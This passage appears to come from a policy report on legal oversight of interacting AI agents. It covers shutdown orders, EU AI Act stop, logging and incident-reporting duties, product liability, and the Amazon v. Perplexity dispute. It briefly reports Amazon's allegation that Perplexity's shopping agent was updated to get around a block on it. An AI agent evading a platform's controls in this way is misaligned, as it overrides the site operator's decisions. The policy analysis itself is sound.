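Congress could make every order expire after, say, 72 hours unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence. This would keep orders from staying in force through neglect, but it could also let a dangerous model return because the investigation was slow. It might be safer for each order to state the test the company must pass, with an independent evaluator checking the result and a court able to intervene if the government kept changing the test.

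Choosing the right test would be difficult. It would have to examine the model's behaviour as well as the repair, because OpenAI's failed restart on 7 July showed that checking the repair alone is not enough. People can reasonably disagree about how much evidence of good behaviour to require.

Each deployer would also need to check its agents' unfinished tasks before turning them back on. Suppose the glove buyer's purchasing agent stops on 12 June with an order for 2,000 pairs unfinished, and an employee places the order by phone the next morning. If the agent resumes on 1 July from its last saved step, it will order the gloves again. If thousands of agents resume at once, suppliers could receive many outdated orders that look valid.

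To avoid this, the buyer would have to compare the agent's unfinished tasks with what staff had done in the meantime, cancel old approvals and check current prices. The provider could help by restoring access in stages, starting with a few customers. It could not do the comparison, because only the buyer and the supplier know which orders people have already placed by phone.

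## The EU AI Act's stop, logging and incident-reporting duties

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires companies that supply or use AI systems for sensitive purposes to keep logs, make sure a person can stop the system and report serious incidents. These are standing duties, whereas the American shutdown bills mainly concern emergency stops for the most powerful models. Most of the EU duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, days before they were due to start.

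The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and assessing loan applicants. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them.

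Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends mainly on its purpose. A bank's agent that assesses people's credit would be high-risk, but the glove buyer's purchasing agent would not. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", and its guidance does not discuss agents with different owners that affect one another. In May 2026 the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect these guidelines to influence regulators, although they are not strictly binding.

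### What applies in December 2026

The Commission proposed the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Companies and member states had complained that the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, those duties now start on 2 August 2028.

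The European Commission publishes the amended Act article by article, including *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 25* on the supply chain, *Article 26* on deployers, *Article 73* on incident reports and *Article 79* on the authorities' powers. For a credit agent, the timetable is now as follows:

| Provision | What it requires or allows | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs, which the provider must keep | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
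| Article 14 | Human oversight, including a way to stop the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25 | Agreements between a high-risk provider and its suppliers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | The deployer's duties to monitor, suspend use, inform others and keep logs | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Applies since 2 August 2026, probably with little effect |
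| Articles 79 to 82 | Authorities' powers to investigate and restrict AI systems | Apply since 2 August 2026, with few duties to enforce |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but probably no one has to file a report under it yet. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems was postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that entered service before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a credit agent this month could apparently run it well beyond December 2027 without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as it does not change the design significantly. A court might read these provisions differently.

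An authority can already investigate any AI system that may present a risk, but the rules it could enforce against a credit agent today mostly ban certain practices and require that people be told they are dealing with AI. The disclosure rule doesn't cover an agent that talks only to other machines, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. A borrower wrongly refused credit would have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and consumer credit.

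### Two banks and a data agent

Suppose in 2028 a Dutch bank uses a credit agent it built itself, and a Spanish bank uses one it bought from a software vendor. Both agents entered service after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk duties apply. Both credit agents consult a data agent run by an Irish company. The data agent checks whether applicants have the jobs they claim, and reports how often lenders have recently refused other people with the same employer.

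The Irish company does not treat its agent as high-risk, because the agent supplies facts and the banks do the credit assessment. If the agent gave each applicant a credit score, it would be high-risk too.

A payroll firm used by several retail chains with shops in both countries then changes its name. The data agent can no longer match the payslips, so it marks the workers' jobs as unconfirmed. The Dutch agent refuses these applicants and reports the refusals to the data agent. The Spanish agent would normally accept an unconfirmed job, but it refuses too because the refusal rate for the same employers is now high. This pushes the rate up, and the Dutch agent begins refusing even workers whose jobs the data agent has confirmed. In three weeks, the banks wrongly refuse 4,500 people.

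The Act would divide the duties like this:

| Party | Logs | Stop | Whom it must tell about a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch bank, as provider and deployer | Its own agent's | Build in a stop, and suspend use if the agent may present a risk | Dutch supervisor |
| Spanish bank, as deployer | Those of its agent's logs that it controls | Suspend use if the agent may present a risk | Vendor first, then Spanish supervisor |
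| Vendor, as provider | Those of the Spanish agent's logs that it controls | Build in a stop for the bank's staff to use | Spanish supervisor |
| Data company | None, unless a contract requires them | None, unless a contract requires one | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

### Separate logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where a system may pose a risk, and help its provider and deployer monitor it. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records already required by financial law.

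In the example, the Dutch log would record a refusal after an unconfirmed job, and the Spanish log would record a refusal after a high refusal rate. The Spanish bank could not tell from its own log that another bank's mistakes had produced that rate. Only the data company could connect the two refusals, and the Act does not require it to keep a log.

The Act also has no equivalent of the US stock market's Consolidated Audit Trail, so both banks could comply fully and still have no common reference number for their requests to the data agent. They would need a shared design, such as the signed logs with common identifiers that some companies are developing for agent purchases.

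Article 25 could help fill this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose AI system, tools or services it uses in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Dutch bank could use the agreement to require the data company to keep logs, share them after an incident and warn the bank when the matching rate suddenly drops. The European Union added breaches of this article to the offences punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

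But each agreement has only two parties. The Dutch bank's contract gives it no right to see what the data agent told the Spanish bank, and the data company may have promised each bank confidentiality. The Spanish bank might not be covered if it connected the data agent itself after buying the credit agent, because the vendor would have had no reason to contract with the data company. If that connection counted as a substantial modification, the Spanish bank would become the provider and take over the vendor's duties. The vendor would then have to give the bank technical documentation and explain the agent's known weaknesses.

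Providers also do not need such an agreement for most free, open-source tools. If both banks had used an open-source data agent, there might have been no company to ask for its logs.

### Two stops with no common plan

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override its output or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. A bank could satisfy this by letting a credit officer switch off the agent and pass waiting applications to staff. Switching off the agent should not automatically reject those applications, because that would repeat the harm the officer was trying to stop.

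Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The rule is demanding in that the deployer must act on a possible risk without waiting for proof of the cause. Knight Capital's staff had no such rule and looked for the cause first.

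The duty is less clear for banks. The Act treats a bank as having met its "monitoring obligation" if it follows the internal-governance rules in financial law. That obligation is in the same paragraph as the duties to suspend use and report incidents. The natural reading is that financial law replaces only the monitoring obligation, but a bank could argue that it replaces the other two duties as well.

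Suppose the Dutch bank notices the refusals and suspends its agent. The bank must tell its supervisor, but it does not have to tell the Spanish bank or the data company. The data agent keeps reporting a high refusal rate, so the Spanish agent keeps refusing people. If the Dutch bank restarts its agent a week later, the agent will read a rate that the Spanish refusals have kept high and will start refusing people again.

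To end the loop, the data company would have to correct its records and delete the false refusals before either bank restarted. The Act neither requires the three companies to agree on that order nor makes one of them responsible for arranging it. Perez found that none of the forty governance instruments in the study gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

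### When a refused loan becomes a serious incident

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system probably contributed to the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer learns of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

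The term "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan does not automatically qualify, but the 4,500 refusals would most plausibly fall into the last category. If most of the applicants belonged to one ethnic group, the case for reporting discrimination would be strong. If they had only a payroll firm in common, the banks might still have to report that they had used inaccurate personal data, which EU data protection law forbids. Their lawyers could argue that the drafters did not intend the term to cover honest data errors.

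Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only fundamental-rights breaches. This may apply to the Dutch bank, because banks must already report major IT incidents. The bank could then have nothing to report under the AI Act if the refusals only cost the applicants money.

The two-day limit for widespread infringements probably wouldn't apply either. Under the Act, such an infringement must either cause harm in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the companies are based, or be committed by the same operator in at least three. Two banks in two countries would not normally qualify, however many people they refused.

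The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by August 2025. It published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft does not address the separate duty of providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

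If both providers report, the Commission will probably be the first body to have both accounts, since each national authority must immediately notify it of any serious incident. It would then have a good opportunity to spot the connection, but the Act does not require it to compare the reports, and each provider may blame bad data without identifying the other bank.

The reporting rules also protect evidence unevenly. After an incident, a provider must investigate, but it may not alter its system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has informed the authorities. The data company has no such duty, so it could fix its matching program on the first day and overwrite the old records, destroying the best evidence of how the loop began.

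### What the authorities could order

A bank's financial supervisor is normally the responsible authority for its high-risk systems, and must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. If the Dutch bank used its full 15 days to report, 22 days could pass between the discovery and the first measure. If neither bank suspended its agent, they could refuse about 4,700 more people in that time.

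Under Article 79, an authority that has reason to think an AI system presents a risk must check whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do so, the authority can restrict the system in its own country and notify the other EU countries. The restriction counts as justified if neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months. Under Article 81, the Commission settles any objection.

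The banks' agents may well comply with the Act, since each responded sensibly to the data it received. Article 82 of the Act still lets an authority require changes to a high-risk system that meets every rule but presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to other public interests (RGPD, *Article 82*).

The data agent is the best place to stop the loop, but it is harder for the authorities to control. Article 79 covers any AI system, but authorities can order a correction under it only if the system breaches the Act. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. If the data company had relied on an exemption for low-risk systems in a listed area, an authority could use Article 80 to challenge that classification. Broader EU product-safety powers might also be available if the risk were serious enough.

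The responsible authority also depends on who built the data agent's model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid of national and central supervision. Under the Omnibus, if the data company built the agent on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would generally have exclusive authority over the agent. A national authority could ask the AI Office to step in, but might wait four months for a decision.

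The Dutch and Spanish supervisors could break the loop more quickly by ordering their own banks to stop using the refusal rate, which would not require any power over the data company. The supervisors would first need to know that the rate was the cause, which neither bank's log would show on its own.

### Does the Act cover harm from interaction?

Perez most clearly criticises the Act's stop rule, which does not specify who may stop a system when many parties share control of it. Perez proposes emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure and a duty to maintain a working stop at every place where someone could halt an agentic system. Reid and colleagues raise a similar concern without discussing EU law.

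The Commission is more optimistic about the Act, at least for agents in general. It maintains that the existing definitions are sufficient and points to the duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. These providers must consider how their models behave as agents. The guidance adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it is classed as having systemic risk.

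The Act's text supports this view better than the Commission's guidance does. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. On a generous reading, the Dutch bank would have to examine how its refusals affected the data agent's later answers, and could have found the loop before it harmed thousands of people.

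How much this achieves depends on whether a provider has to look for information outside its own company. The Dutch bank can analyse what it sends and receives, but not the Spanish bank's refusals unless it has access to them. The provider of the underlying model could analyse even less, since it may not see the loan decisions, or the other bank's agent if that agent runs on a different model.

The Act can therefore probably be made to prevent or uncover many harmful interactions, but it is much weaker at stopping one in progress. The Commission could improve this without new legislation. By September 2027 it must publish guidance and a template for monitoring after release, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. These could recommend that contracts with shared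 suppliers include common reference numbers, an emergency contact and an agreed order for restarting. But guidelines could not force a company outside the high-risk rules to halt its agent.

Singapore addresses the same questions through voluntary guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, require human approval at important points, monitor the agent in use, and agree with outside suppliers who is responsible for what. It is meant for organisations that deploy any kind of agent, so a company does not first have to decide whether its agent is high-risk. Both banks, the data company and the three firms in the glove order could follow it from the outset. But it creates no new power to make any of them hand over a log or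 stop an agent.

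## Liability when several organisations' agents cause one harm

The AI Act can require a company to keep logs or suspend a system, but people harmed by an AI system have to seek compensation under liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Under the new directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took care, and software now counts as a product.

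### A house fire and three manufacturers

Suppose a family in Belgium buys a home battery in 2027 and connects it to a household agent from a software company. The agent buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it back when prices rise. It trades with an agent that an electricity supplier built for its own use. One night the two agents respond to each other's offers so quickly that the battery switches between charging and discharging several hundred times. It overheats, and the fire causes €400,000 of damage to the house. Every instruction is valid, and each agent is doing what its owner wants.

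All three companies could be liable as manufacturers. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so it covers the electricity supplier. The battery maker may also be liable for a defect in the household agent if it authorised the agent's connection to the battery, because the agent could then count as a component of the battery.

The family must still show that a product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Proving this is difficult when each agent works properly on its own. But courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product, including by connecting them. The family could argue that anyone selling an agent that trades with other agents should expect rapid exchanges and limit how often the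 battery can switch. If nobody could have foreseen the loop, there may be no defective product, and the family would get nothing under the directive.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence should weaken as researchers publish more about how agents react to one another. The knowledge that counts is that of the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, including any time when it can still update the product. A company that updates its agent every month therefore can't rely only on what people knew when the agent first went on sale.

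### What the family would have to prove

A claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The family has no access to the agents' records, so the directive makes proof easier in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present complex records in an understandable form. If the electricity supplier refuses to hand over its agent's log, the court will presume that the agent was defective.

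Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the evidence is too complex for the family to prove its case even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. A defendant may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Some of this builds on earlier rulings. In a 2015 case described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. Evidence that other copies of the household agent had overheated batteries could similarly help the family.

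These rules work better when a single product is opaque than when any of several products could have caused the harm. If the evidence suggests that only one of the three products was defective, but not which one, the chance for each is about one in three, and a court might find that no particular product was "likely" to be defective. Some national laws have rules for this. Germany's civil code can make several participants liable when nobody can establish which of them caused the damage. The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had fired carelessly and one of them hit the claimant. But both hunters were at fault, whereas two of the three manufacturers may have sold safe products.

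The duty to disclose evidence also covers only defendants, and only evidence they hold, so the family would have to sue the electricity supplier to obtain its log under this rule. A company that never kept a log might have nothing to disclose, which gives companies an incentive to keep fewer records unless the AI Act or a contract requires them.

### Who pays the family, and who pays whom

If the court finds both the battery maker and the software company liable, they are jointly and severally liable. The family can collect the whole €400,000 from whichever company can pay, and that company must then try to recover a share from the other. If a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the fire, that does not reduce the family's compensation.

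National law determines how the companies divide the loss, except that the directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover anything from a small business whose software it builds into its product. But no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the family.

This arrangement protects the family from one company's bankruptcy and from a long dispute over each company's share of the blame. It can be harsh on a wealthy manufacturer that played a small part in the accident. But manufacturers are better placed than the family to choose their business partners and require them to carry insurance.

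### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals can have a claim for their own losses under the directive. It covers death, injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It also covers financial losses that follow from this damage, such as the family's hotel bills. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss, which is the kind that business agents are most likely to cause. Several of the cases in earlier sections would therefore fall outside it:

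| Harm | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The family's house, furniture and hotel bills | Yes, if a product was defective |
| The family's battery, if it was the defective product | No |
| Tools that a family member uses only for work | No |
| The glove buyer's surplus of 98,000 pairs | No: the buyer is a company and its loss is financial |
| Hugging Face's rebuilt servers | No: these are a company's professional property |
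| The 4,500 people whom two banks wrongly refused credit | Generally no, unless a refusal caused a medically recognised illness |
| Family photographs that a home user's agent deletes | Yes, but free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt |

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 to replace the country's 1989 act. If a country misses the deadline, a person harmed there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. But the courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

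National laws may also differ on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Countries may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if they can show a public interest. The family could therefore win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence.

### The proposal that would have covered more companies

The directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A business that merely uses somebody else's agent is usually liable only under a contract or a national rule on fault. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, if a company had broken a duty of care, presume that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

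In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Many businesses had argued that the proposal would duplicate the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal.

The objection about duplication is fair for defective products that injure consumers, but much weaker for the two banks. Their customers would have to rely on contract, data protection, discrimination or general fault law, which varies between countries. The proposal would have made it easier for a refused applicant to find out whether a bank had been careless, though it would not have made the banks pay for every mistake.

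### When a precaution is worth paying for

Liability should also make firms more careful beforehand. Suppose a firm can spend $40,000 testing how its agent behaves with other companies' agents, and the tests would cut the chance of a $1 million harm from 10% to 5%. The expected harm would fall by $50,000, so the tests are worth the money.

The firm compares the $40,000 with what it expects to save in compensation. It will run the tests if

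*q* × Δ*p* × *L* ≥ *c*

where *q* is the chance that the claimant can identify the firm and prove its role, Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *L* is what the firm would then pay, and *c* is the cost of the precaution. If the claimant succeeds only half the time, the expected saving is 0.5 × 0.05 × $1 million = $25,000. The firm saves its $40,000 and leaves the agent untested. It would need to expect a claimant to succeed at least 80% of the time before the tests became worthwhile.

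A reasonable estimate is that investigators could identify the responsible agent about half the time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested automated ways of finding the agent responsible when a team of agents failed. With access to the team's full log, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. Signed logs and better investigators could raise this figure, but the task would be harder when the agents have different owners.

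Joint and several liability changes the calculation when two firms share responsibility. Under the table's assumptions, the two firms split the loss equally whenever both can pay. Where a claimant may fail to identify them, each firm has a 50% chance of being identified, independently of the other.

| Situation | What the firm expects to pay if the harm occurs | Expected saving from the tests | Does it run them? |
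|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, always identified | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| One firm, identified half the time | $500,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Two firms, each identified half the time and liable only for its own half | $250,000 | $12,500 | No |
| The same two firms, jointly and severally liable | $375,000 | $18,750 | No |
| Two firms, both identified, jointly and severally liable | $500,000 | $25,000 | No |
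| The same, but the other firm is bankrupt | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| One firm, always identified, with assets of $300,000 | $300,000 | $15,000 | No |

Joint and several liability is clearly better for the claimant. If two firms are each identified half the time, average compensation rises from $500,000 to $750,000, because the claimant needs to find only one of them. The firms' incentives to be careful improve less, since each still expects the other to pay part of the bill. Those incentives are strongest for a firm that must also pay a bankrupt partner's share.

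If a court instead divided the loss by fault, a firm that had skipped obvious tests might have to bear most of the $1 million, which could make the tests worthwhile again.

The firm with $300,000 can't lose more than that, however good the evidence is, so it treats a $1 million harm as a $300,000 one. A company could exploit this by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. If another firm is jointly liable, the claimant may still receive full compensation, but that won't make the subsidiary more careful.

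### Can a company blame its AI?

Air Canada tried a version of this argument after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

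The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned one company and one human customer. The same basic principle would apply to a supplier whose sales agent misquotes a price to another firm's agent, but the supplier could dispute whether the buyer acted reasonably in letting software rely on the quote without checking it.

California has enacted a similar principle. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

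The law blocks only that defence. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was more at fault. In a case with several agents, each firm could therefore blame the other firms' agents instead of its own AI.

In California, defendants at fault are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each is liable only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose an accident causes $600,000 of economic loss and $400,000 of pain and suffering, and a court finds one firm 20% at fault. The claimant can collect up to $680,000 from that firm: all $600,000 of the economic loss and $80,000 for pain and suffering.

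Ordinary negligence law in the US leaves many of the same gaps as the EU directive. A claimant must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income in negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Outside businesses that lose income when an agent market fails would probably face the same objection.

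Agency law, which holds people responsible for those who act for them, also fits AI agents imperfectly because software can't owe duties or pay damages. Courts therefore generally treat software as a tool of the person or company using it. In contract law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

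The glove order could therefore bind both firms. But if they attached different meanings to "unit" and neither had reason to know what the other meant, a court might find that they had never made a contract. The buyer would probably have to establish this in court, against the supplier's argument that its catalogue made the meaning clear.

Two federal bills from 2025 would change the law in different directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring product-liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if they published technical information about their systems. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027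 unless Congress passes them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep Perplexity's agent off its site entirely, without waiting for it to cause a large loss. The agent, an optional assistant in Perplexity's Comet web browser, can shop for the user. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself so that Amazon could block it.

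Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies settled terms, but had then changed course. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet within a day to get around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly disguised its assistant.

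Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. It had no obvious alternative among newer laws. Perez notes that Congress has created no rules for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws instead impose duties such as reporting and assessment.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, which could have compensated Perplexity if the order proved wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the judge refused because there was too little information to estimate the loss. An appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's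 *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The same court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot itself break this law.
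2. Perplexity could still break the law by using the assistant to enter Amazon's computers. But Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They communicate with the browser on the user's machine.
3. On this evidence, the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. Perplexity does not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.
4. Courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly. On Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity to gain access.

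The court also found little evidence that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, takes the decision as support for the blog's earlier criticism of the district court. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, suggests that the ruling may give AI developers some protection.

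That protection is narrow, because the court limited its ruling to the evidence before it and said the result could differ if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant. The court also left open whether Perplexity might have to pay for harm the assistant caused, so the user who "accesses" a website under an anti-hacking law is not necessarily the one who pays when an agent places a disastrous order there.

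Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That is the latest reported ruling as of early December, but the case continues in the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

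Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told users that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had accepted. The appeals court had said its ruling didn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through such conditions.

A platform can therefore refuse an agent without a court order, provided it can recognise the agent. But Amazon's terms of service are a contract with its customers, so if it can't block an agent technically, it may have to penalise people who thought they were just shopping. Amazon also sells its own AI shopping tools, so a refusal meant to protect customers may also keep out a competitor.

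### Five ways to allocate the loss

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt examines why the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as rewards, punishment and supervision, may fail with software. Pay and penalties don't affect software the way they affect staff, and an agent may act too quickly or obscurely for a person to supervise. The problem is worse when agents hand tasks to sub-agents. Kolt argues for making agents' activity more visible and for liability rules that place responsibility on people and companies. This doesn't settle which company should pay when several are involved.

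Under **strict liability**, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for strict liability for some advanced AI, combined with punitive damages. The injured person doesn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which courts may find hard to judge for a new technology. But the firm in the example still skips the tests if it expects to escape liability half the time. A court could correct for this by doubling the damages to $2 million, which would restore the expected saving to $50,000. However, a firm with $300,000 couldn't pay that much, and a firm that was identified might complain that it was paying for those that weren't.

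Under **negligence**, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A well-known American formula, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. A firm is therefore negligent if it skips $40,000 of tests that would prevent $50,000 of expected harm.

Negligence can give the firm a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing. If the firm skips the tests, the harm has a 10% chance of occurring and the firm has a 50% chance of being identified, so it expects to pay $50,000. Running the tests costs $40,000 and removes that liability entirely. This advantage disappears if courts make the firm pay only for accidents that the tests would have prevented, because its expected payment for skipping them is then $25,000, less than the tests cost. Negligence also requires a court to know which tests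 were reasonable, and the industry has no settled practice yet for testing agents against strangers' agents.

Another approach puts the duty on **the party best able to prevent the harm**, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. US brokers have such a duty for orders that go through them to an exchange. For agent purchases, the best choice might be the company that issues the payment token, because it can refuse a $200,000 payment without knowing anything about gloves. But it couldn't prevent the battery fire, so lawmakers would have to choose a different party for each kind of failure. A company that has to pay for every bad transaction but earns little from good ones will also probably block too many transactions.

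**Compulsory insurance** addresses the problem of a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. If the firm with $300,000 must insure the full $1 million, a fair premium would be about $100,000 without the tests and $50,000 with them, ignoring the insurer's costs. The lower premium makes the tests worthwhile, as long as the insurer can check that the firm ran them. Insurance doesn't solve the identification problem, though. An insurer that expects to pay only half the claims would cut the premium by just $25,000 if the firm ran the tests.

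Firms that know one another can **allocate losses by contract**. In the example of two solvent firms that share the loss equally, the tests would save each firm $25,000, so neither will spend $40,000 on them alone. If they agree to pay $20,000 each, both come out $5,000 ahead. The glove buyer, supplier and carrier could also agree in advance who bears the cost of a misread unit. But a powerful customer may use such a contract to push every loss onto a small supplier, and the contract can't reduce what an outsider such as the Belgian family is owed.

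These approaches can be combined. Companies that already trade with one another should probably start with a contract backed by insurance, since they can agree on shares of liability, evidence and a procedure for cancelling orders. Parties with no existing relationship have more need of joint and several liability, because they have no chance to negotiate. Neither arrangement will do much to encourage care if the parties can't establish whose agents were involved.

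### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have been moving to restrict cover for AI, whereas compulsory insurance would expand it. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer refuse claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted even broader exclusions for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.

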